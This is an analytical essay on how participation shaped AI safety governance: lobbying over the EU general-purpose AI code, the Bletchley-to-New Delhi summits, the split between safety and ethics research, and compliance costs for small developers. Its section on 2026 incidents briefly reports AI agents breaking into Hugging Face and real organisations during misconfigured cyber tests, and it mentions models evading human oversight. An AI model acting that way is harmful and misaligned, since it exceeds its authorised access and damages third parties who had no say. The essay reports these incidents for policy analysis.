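The code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", which the AI Act defines as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the first draft, in which large-scale discrimination was one of six such risks. The second draft kept it on the mandatory list, along with cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight.

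In papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that assessing the risk of discrimination should become optional. In March 2025 the chairs removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a company to assess it only if the company could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

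Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies "got their way", and the third draft did do what they had asked. But there are at least two other explanations. The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the Act's own definition, and that other laws and other parts of the Act would deal better with the rest. The AI Office also had doubts. It suggested in a note in the second draft, before anyone could comment on that draft, that the list of risks might belong in its guidelines instead of the code. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, perhaps a trade association, but it does not explain why the chairs agreed. Company influence is a reasonable guess, but the published evidence does little to confirm it.

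5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and others objected in a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, that the third draft had made action on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. For child sexual abuse material, the change was smaller than the letter implies, because the second draft had already placed it in a lower tier of risks that companies only had to consider. The third draft weakened that tier by adding the tests of foreseeability and capability.

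The chairs had defended their approach partly by saying it would make compliance easy, since it built on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories replied that only one of those frameworks contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse content. This looks like the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees described. The companies had written the frameworks for their own purposes, and a drafter who starts from them is likely to adopt the companies' list of risks.

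The final text reversed part of the change. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a company must first list possible risks of several types, including risks to fundamental rights, and then determine which are systemic. Only cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control go through to full assessment automatically. The campaigners therefore regained a requirement that companies look for discrimination, though companies do not have to assess it in every case.

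Their letter may have helped, but eight current and former members of the European Parliament had raised the same concern, and they probably carried more weight with the Commission than a charity would. A matching change after a request doesn't prove that the request caused it, whether the request came from 5Rights or Google.

### Testing by outsiders

The chairs moved in the direction that companies had opposed on outside testing. The second draft required a company to use outside assessors before release only for risks where it could not show that its model was at least as safe as those already on the EU market, or where its own staff lacked the expertise to judge.

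In the third draft, the chairs extended this requirement to every systemic risk that the company had identified, unless the model was as safe as one already on sale. They also made concessions by starting the duty only in November 2025 and letting companies turn down testers who would not protect their trade secrets. A company that found no qualified tester could still release its model, but had to treat the missing test as a reason for extra caution. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the final text kept the requirement, but exempted both models similar to ones already shown to be safe and companies that search and find nobody qualified.

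According to the chairs' unusually informative notes in the second draft, providers said that there were too few competent testers, that the work might be onerous and unnecessary, and that the duty could turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants pressed for mandatory tests. The chairs then widened the duty, so access to the workshops did not let companies decide everything.

It is still hard to credit the civil society groups with the result, because the chairs may have favoured outside testing from the start and the companies may have fought harder on other issues. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry did resist outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

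The companies did better on copyright. The early drafts would have required them to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft reduced this to a reasonable effort to find out how the data had been collected, and the final code has no separate measure on it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

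The 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories pointed out that, under the third draft's testing rule, outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had selected. If a company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the code does not require an outsider to test for it.

### Easier duties for small providers

The help for small firms was mostly in a chapter that few of them will use. The second draft had only a general principle that duties should reflect a provider's size. In the third, the chairs added specific options for companies with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. If such a company could not meet the scientific standards for testing, it could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. It could also put one board member in charge of overseeing risk, instead of the committee a larger company would need.

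The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the principle of simpler compliance for small firms and extends it to "small mid-caps", firms somewhat above the usual size limit. Small firms' comments may have shaped the details, but the principle came from Article 56 of the AI Act, so any successful lobbying for it took place before the drafting of the code began.

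The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs assumed that very few companies would make them. A ten-person firm that adapts an existing model will mostly care about transparency, copyright and what it can learn from the model's developer.

### The case for listening to providers

The Commission had good reasons to give developers extra time with the chairs, since developers have to carry out the code and know things about running large models that outsiders don't. The Act allowed the AI Office to involve civil society but did not oblige it to. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission had included civil society and given providers direct access.

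Some changes between the second and third drafts look like improvements. The chairs dropped a duty to monitor models after they are retired, which is hard with an open-weight model because anyone can keep running a copy. They asked companies to forecast dangerous capabilities instead of harmful outcomes, which are harder to predict. They also removed an indicator based on the engineering hours spent on a test. Developers are the most likely to have spotted such problems, although the chairs usually credited "stakeholder feedback" without saying whose it was.

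Marcelin and Apraxine found that some large companies still thought the final code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained unhappy. Each side has a reason to complain whatever it gets, so complaints from both do not show that the chairs struck the right balance.

The code is voluntary and would look like a failure if the main developers refused to sign, which gave companies a form of pressure that charities lacked. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but the Commission could finish the code without it. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse if they left.

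Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) went further in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claiming that the Commission gave a few US companies exclusive access to a late version. They cite no document for this. Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which signed the civil society letter. They make a stronger legal point, that the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and that the Commission can formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission therefore had more leverage than it seemed to think. Still, each company that doesn't sign leaves the AI Office with another set of self-designed safety measures to check.

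### Who signed, and how the code is used

The European Commission (2025) listed about two dozen signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several much smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta did not sign any of the code, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Google and Microsoft signed the final text even though they had lobbied hard against the second draft.

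Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in another way. These benefits began to matter more in August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models. The office can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

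Others had used the code before then. In November 2025, the evaluator METR drew mainly on the safety chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical frontier developer. Through such a document, an independent evaluator can shape company practice after the drafting has ended. But the example is about catastrophic risks, so a company that copied it would still have to decide for itself how to address discrimination.

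It is harder to see from outside how the AI Office has applied the code since August 2026, because companies send their full risk reports to the office and, since the third draft, have had to publish them only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. For the rights groups, the case to watch for is a report in which a company considered discrimination but left it off its list of systemic risks. If the office accepts such reports without asking for reasons, the duty the groups regained in the final text will have little effect.

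## How the choice of participants changes the meaning of safety

The EU code lets each company decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk of its model. People also choose which harms count long before anyone drafts a code. People at AI safety meetings talk about the harms they know from their own work. The organisers put some of these harms on the agenda, researchers build tests for them, and companies report whether their models passed. After a few years, "safe" in practice means "passed those tests", even if nobody argued that the other harms were unimportant.

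Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and a small software firm adapts it to rank job applicants. The table lists the risks that four participants would probably raise first.

| Participant | Risks it would raise first | Tests or safeguards it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Help with biological weapons or cyber attacks; a model that evades human control | Expert-written questions and simulated attacks before release |
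| Small firm that adapts the model | Unexplained errors on unusual CVs; liability for a fault in someone else's model | Documentation from the developer; accuracy tests on real CVs |
| Union | Bias by name, age or postcode; rejection without a reason | Matched applications that differ only in the name; a right of appeal |
| National security agency | A hostile state that strips out the safeguards; hidden flaws in the model | Attempts to remove the safeguards; checks on where the model came from |

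All four lists are sensible. But if only the laboratory and the agency attend, the model could pass every test and still rank a qualified applicant lower because of her surname. With only the union and the software firm present, it could treat applicants fairly and still help someone grow a pathogen. The agency's list can also become very broad. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that once people see AI as a cold war with China, even limits on the supply of advanced chips become a safety measure.

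*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already used a dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union and Amazon Web Services to show how vague the word "safety" is. The same vagueness affects how researchers classify papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research treats race, used a language model to sort papers into AI safety, AI ethics and general machine learning. The definitions it had to give the model put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. The study acknowledges that its finding that "race research is classified as ethics" therefore follows partly from those definitions, so it added checks that do not depend on the labels, such as how often safety papers deal with race at all.

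A government that hosts a summit has to choose a definition as well, and it also chooses the guests.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who took part | Risks in the final text | What signatories agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU; ten companies in a session on testing; a few civil society groups | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; bias, privacy and rights in an earlier paragraph | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks; develop national policies; meet again |
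| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, 27 and the EU the ministers' statement, China neither; 16 companies made separate commitments | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; a general reference to the "full spectrum" of risks | Work on thresholds for severe risk; link up safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | People from over 100 countries; 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, the US and UK did not | Digital divides, market concentration, effects on work, energy use, false information | Support a platform for public-interest AI; set up observatories on jobs and energy |
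| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the text, including the US, UK, China and Russia; the public could attend | None under that name; a mention of "potential security aspects" | Nothing binding; they took note of voluntary schemes on access, skills and energy |

More than 100 organisations objected to the first summit before it began. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* describes their open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The letter was coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union federations with hundreds of millions of members. They complained that the workers and communities most affected by AI had no place at the summit, and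 that the agenda dwelt on remote "existential risks". They pointed instead to people fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode.

Sunak had given his reasons in a speech on 26 October. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He wanted countries to agree a first international statement on such risks. That is a fair purpose for a two-day meeting, which cannot deal with every harm from AI.

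In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating governments called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". But they mostly pointed to work on these issues in other international bodies, and the agenda at the end of the text is about frontier risk. A declaration can therefore mention an everyday harm without giving anyone a duty to measure it.

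Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, a US research institute critical of large technology companies, attended both days of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she called herself one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" and asked whose safety the summit was about. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit as a "broad and inclusive discussion".

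A fairly broad range of states took part in the summit. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined the declaration, but neither they nor China is listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the leaders' session on testing. It lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Less powerful states thus helped endorse a general description of the risks, while a smaller and mostly richer group discussed with the companies how to test for them.

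Later summits brought in many more states. Three African countries joined the Bletchley declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. The subject of the declarations also changed. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, but neither "risk" nor "safety" occurs in the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

Civil society also gained more access to the summits. A working group on governance before the Paris summit included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. In New Delhi, civil society groups ran sessions in the main programme.

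However, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues concluded in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (March 2026) that this access had not given civil society or academics control of the agenda or the outcomes. Organisers increasingly invited them to speak on panels but kept them out of the track where governments made decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present. The summits also have no permanent secretariat or agreed way to collect outside comments, so each host starts afresh and a charity cannot plan more than one summit ahead. Hickok and colleagues want more influence for groups like their own, and they organised a side event in New Delhi with over 400 participants. But they reported little influence even with the access that critics of Bletchley had asked for.

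"Civil society" can also mean different groups of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, lists 19 civil society reviewers, including RAND, the Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Most are research bodies, and none is a trade union. These reviewers may well be better than a union at checking the science, but they are less likely to have members who have been fired by an algorithm.

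### Whether the guests or the hosts moved the agenda

The politics of the host governments could also explain the changes of subject in the table, and in several cases they explain them better than the arrival of new participants does.

The agenda widened at the Seoul summit, but the range of participants hardly did. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the discussion had expanded to include more known harms. He pointed to British grants for research into "systemic AI safety", the study of AI's effects on society. The grants were part of an £8.5 million programme. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in the same article that the shortage of unions and civil society groups had not necessarily improved. The letter may have had some influence from outside the summit, or the British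 government may have wanted to study these harms anyway.

After the Paris summit, the British government narrowed its definition of safety. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that the institute would no longer consider bias or freedom of expression. Civil society was more involved in Paris than at Bletchley, so attendance does not easily explain the change.

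The US signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul under one president, refused to sign in Paris under another, and endorsed the voluntary New Delhi text a year later. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI projects just before the summit, indicated that Europe would simplify its rules. A seat on a working group would not have changed these national economic policies.

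The New Delhi summit is the best test of whether access for civil society drove the agenda. If it had, the declaration should cover rights and discrimination more than the earlier texts did, but it covers neither. The part on affordable computing, skills and local innovation grew instead, and these matter a great deal to the host and to many of the states that joined. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that the summit was the first of the series in the Global South.

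The host's politics therefore explain more of the change than the attendance of non-governmental groups does. But hosting is also a way for a state outside the leading AI powers to take part, and apparently a much stronger one than attending. India, for example, co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted its own. There have been only four summits, each with a different host, guest list and political climate, so nobody can properly separate these causes.

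The agenda did affect what people measured. In New Delhi, companies promised to work together on evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The promise is voluntary, but it covers a subject that unions had wanted attention on since 2023.

Hosting a summit does not give a country power over AI models. At the Paris summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" (United Nations). Hickok and colleagues warn that poorer countries may have to rent models from large technology companies. They add that the White House and US AI companies increasingly use the word "sovereignty" to promote American products.

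Even Canada has this problem. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, held under rules that kept most speakers anonymous. One policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back up the demand. A week earlier, according to BetaKit, the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model. Another speaker claimed that staff at the frontier companies privately wanted mid-sized countries to step in. This claim is second-hand, and the staff's wishes would not bind their employers.

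### How researchers drew the boundary

Researchers had begun to treat safety and fairness as separate subjects well before the summits. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five technical research problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave the field much of its moral purpose.

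Researchers studying discrimination and accountability formed a separate community in the same years, with its own conferences, such as FAccT and AIES. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites four ways the two communities deal with each other: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, working in parallel on separate problems, and trying to connect.

In July 2023, a few months before Bletchley, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?". According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. In the hiring case, a technical test would check whether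 the model gives equal CVs equal scores. A sociotechnical study would also examine how recruiters use the scores, because a small error matters much more if they read only the top ten CVs. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers in other fields have long worked this way.

The argument did get the two sides talking. Two weeks after Bletchley, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

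*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and co-authors, examines how the safety community forms its views, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They use "epistemic community" to mean a group that shares values as well as methods for deciding what is true. They argue that members of the safety community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching the people who write rules. Money also helped the community gain influence. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of its organisations before his exchange went bankrupt.

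This is a plausible account of how the likely participants are determined years before anyone is invited. But Ahmed and co-authors chose not to study the AI ethics community in the same depth, so they cannot show that it is any less close-knit. How people came to fear a catastrophe also doesn't determine whether they are right to fear it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder criticism that AI safety researchers, by building their own institutions, escaped the drawbacks of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

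In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) questioned whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk. They found 2,666 papers by searching two research databases on 1 November 2023, and added 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers. After reading and filtering, they kept 383 and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning messy or unusual data that cause a model to fail. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", which includes the papers on existential risk.

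These results depend heavily on how the papers were chosen. The review searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common in ordinary machine learning. It left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and included few papers that had not been peer reviewed, and it acknowledges both limits. It also excluded papers about one particular application, which probably ruled out studies of bias in hiring software, and discrimination is not one of its eight types. The review is good evidence that many engineers have worked on AI safety without thinking about extinction, but much weaker evidence on whether safety should include the concerns of the union in the hiring example.

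### The objection that a broad definition dilutes the work

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the broadest definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They call this definition simple and appealing, but find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

People who work on catastrophic risk have good reasons to resist that definition. A government institute with 60 testers could assign 20 to each of three dangers. If ministers added nine more dangers but no money, each would get five, which might be too few for a serious test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Hiring bias also has courts, employment regulators and victims who can campaign, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to speak up. A broad agenda could therefore easily neglect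 catastrophic risk, even if every participant takes it seriously.

The summits lend this argument some support. After Seoul, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told Computer Weekly that the summits were the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ministers hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds. It praises the earlier summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Work on thresholds may have continued elsewhere, but it was no longer at the top of the agenda.

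Still, discrimination did not take that place, so a charity that had hoped to gain attention at the expense of existential risk would not have done so. The New Delhi text mentions neither human rights nor weapons, and both sides of the old dispute lost attention to economic development and access to the technology.

Dilution is a serious problem for a single institute with a fixed budget or for a two-day summit, but less so for a country, which can divide responsibility for the harms among several regulators. The narrow definition also has a drawback. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures they associate with extinction risk, though both stress that they do not want to play down existential risk. The two camps may also share more goals than is apparent from their arguments. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to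 AI Safety*, which draws on several perspectives, found "significant overlap" in the outcomes they hope for from AI.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2023 the open letter described the risks on the Bletchley agenda as remote speculation. That description has been harder to defend since July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR reported in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

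The ministers in Seoul described something similar two years earlier. Their statement lists, among severe risks, a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting around safeguards. At the time, this was mostly a warning about future systems. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they strengthen the case for a definition of safety that ranks loss of control among the top risks. They also lend support to the people who insisted on it when many others thought it far-fetched.

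The break-ins also strengthen part of the broad case. A misconfigured test is an ordinary engineering failure, and it fits two of the risk types in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, poor monitoring and poor enforcement of control. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as the avoidance of unintended harm in settings without an attacker. The break-ins blur that distinction because they were accidents to the developers but attacks to the organisations affected. Kak's question about whose safety counts becomes more pressing because those organisations had no say in how the developers ran the tests. The Paris call of November 2026, which came after the break-ins, promised independent testing, but it is too early to know whether outsiders like these organisations will help to decide what testers look for.

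None of this has made bias in hiring models more or less common than it was before July 2026, but a government that moves its testers from bias to runaway agents will know less about that bias.

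## Which small developers and independent groups can stay in the field

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. A firm with one model has to write one safety framework, commission one audit and hire someone who understands the law, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $5 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue at a company with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.01% at one with $50 billion. Committee work also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, but it is voluntary, unlike complying with the law.

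A firm with an 8% profit margin would lose money with a burden of 10%, but not with a burden of 1%. Many AI start-ups make no profit and rely on investors' money, so it matters more to them whether investors will put in another $5 million a year. The formula leaves out costs that grow with the business, such as monitoring users or answering complaints. If every compliance cost grew in line with revenue, the burden would be the same for all firms, and small ones would have no special reason to complain.

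The $5 million figure is invented, and good estimates are scarce. In 2021 a team led by the think tank CEPS estimated for the European Commission that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. For a firm with €2 million in annual revenue, setup alone would take 10% to 17% of that. This forecast predates the AI Act's final text, and a firm that already ran such a system for another product would pay much less.

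Companies also face more than one set of rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite datasets of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. They write that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Most of the rules will not apply to a given start-up, but it has to pay someone to find out which ones do.

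### Why a large company might welcome the cost

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain from something that raises its own costs. In their model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they charge more or sell less, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

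Suppose a large developer sells 100 million subscriptions a year and the rule costs it $5 million, or five cents a subscription. If the rule raises its rivals' costs enough that it can charge ten cents more without losing customers, it earns an extra $10 million and keeps $5 million after paying for the rule. Under this model, prices rise and the rivals lose market share, but they don't necessarily leave the market. Exit matters more when the cost is fixed. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it raises prices mainly by driving some firms out or discouraging new ones.

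The model only partly fits AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete mostly with each other, and $5 million is trivial to all of them. Free open-weight models also hold prices down. Pushing out a hundred small firms might therefore do little to raise a frontier developer's prices, but it could matter a great deal in a narrow market, such as hospital software, where small firms are the main competition.

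Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) models a market in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so they pay a price that reflects average quality. Good sellers may then leave because that price does not cover the cost of their higher quality. A minimum standard can bring them back. Start-ups tend to forget this argument for safety rules, even though a careful small developer gains when buyers no longer have to assume the worst about a company they have never heard of.

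In Leland's model, problems arise when the industry sets its own standard. Imagine ten sellers with quality scores from 1 to 10, and an average of 5.5. A minimum of 4 removes three of them and raises the average to 7. A minimum of 8 leaves only three sellers, with an average of 9. The remaining sellers can charge more because quality is higher and supply is smaller. Customers who wanted a cheaper product of quality 5 can no longer buy one, but the remaining sellers don't consider that loss when they choose the standard. Leland concluded that an industry could set its standard too high or too low, and thought too high was more likely.

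In this model, exit follows from the assumptions that each seller's quality is fixed and that the regulator can measure it. Real developers can improve, for example by hiring a security team. Quality is also harder to measure in AI than in most products, and if nobody can measure it well, a standard may reward the company with the best paperwork.

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety regulation is open to capture by the companies it regulates. He considers how likely capture is but does not measure it in an existing law. His argument does not imply that governments should leave AI unregulated, since a company that fends off every rule also serves its own interests. The models of Salop and Scheffman and of Leland suggest looking for capture in rules with a high fixed cost, a standard written by the firms that already meet it, and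 no exemption for other firms.

### What a threshold changes

A legislature can remove most of the burden on small firms by exempting them. The main AI laws base these exemptions on the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or both.

| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | Every provider of such a model, whatever its revenue |
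| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million |

Illinois' SB 315 also uses a revenue test. Such tests matter most for a company that trains a very large model before it has many customers. In California, that company still has to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish and follow a full safety framework. In the EU, even a company with no revenue has the full duties once its model passes 10²⁵ operations, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

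The cost of training at these computing limits can be roughly estimated by assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training at the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, and training at the American limit of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost equals 36% of the training cost at the EU's limit and under 4% at the American one. The American limit therefore mostly applies to companies for which compliance is a small extra expense. The EU's limit can apply to a well-funded start-up that will notice the cost, and it will apply to more of them as chips get cheaper, unless the Commission raises it.

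Thresholds can discourage companies just below them from growing. If a firm with a 20% profit margin passes a threshold of $500 million in revenue and suddenly owes $5 million a year, it must grow to $525 million before it is as well off as before. Few companies would stop growing to avoid that. If the threshold were $50 million, the firm would have to reach $75 million, and staying small or selling to a company already above the threshold would start to look sensible. A high threshold therefore exempts more firms and makes the added expense easier to absorb for those that cross it.

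An exempt firm can still end up with the duties because its customers or hosts pass them on. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri and colleagues). The law binds the employer, but an employer will naturally ask the vendor for the audit, and a two-person vendor may have to pay for it. The actual burden may be small so far. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had publicly posted an audit. The study could not determine how many of the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software.

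The EU has tried to limit this kind of inheritance for firms that adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a firm normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaching that threshold would cost more than $4 million on the assumptions above. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on a firm's own data, costs far less. But a bank or hospital can still demand the same documents from every supplier.

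### The risk that exemptions leave

A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models could be. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was reportedly valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without having sold a product. If a company like that trained a dangerous model, a test based on the previous year's sales would group it with local software shops.

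Computing power is a better measure, but it also misses some cases. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. For this reason, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models. Open-weight models add another difficulty because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long warned about small models that people can download and customise.

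A legislature that wants small firms to survive has to leave some risk unregulated, and how much depends on which dangers concern it. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes sense if the worst dangers appear first in the largest models, since regulators then get a warning before smaller models gain the same abilities. It makes much less sense for biased hiring software, which a firm can build with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

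### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The best evidence on how a technology rule affects small firms comes from two groups of economists who studied the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. These vendors do jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of that rise came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

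By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to about where they started, except among advertising vendors, the group regulators had watched most closely. This is consistent with website owners panicking in May and relaxing when few fines arrived, though the study cannot show that this was the cause.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors, found a larger change. The researchers followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave. In the quarters after it took effect, the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the researchers worried more about the apps that were never launched. Nobody can predict which new app will become popular, so half as many attempts means fewer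 successes later. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, not counting any value they place on privacy.

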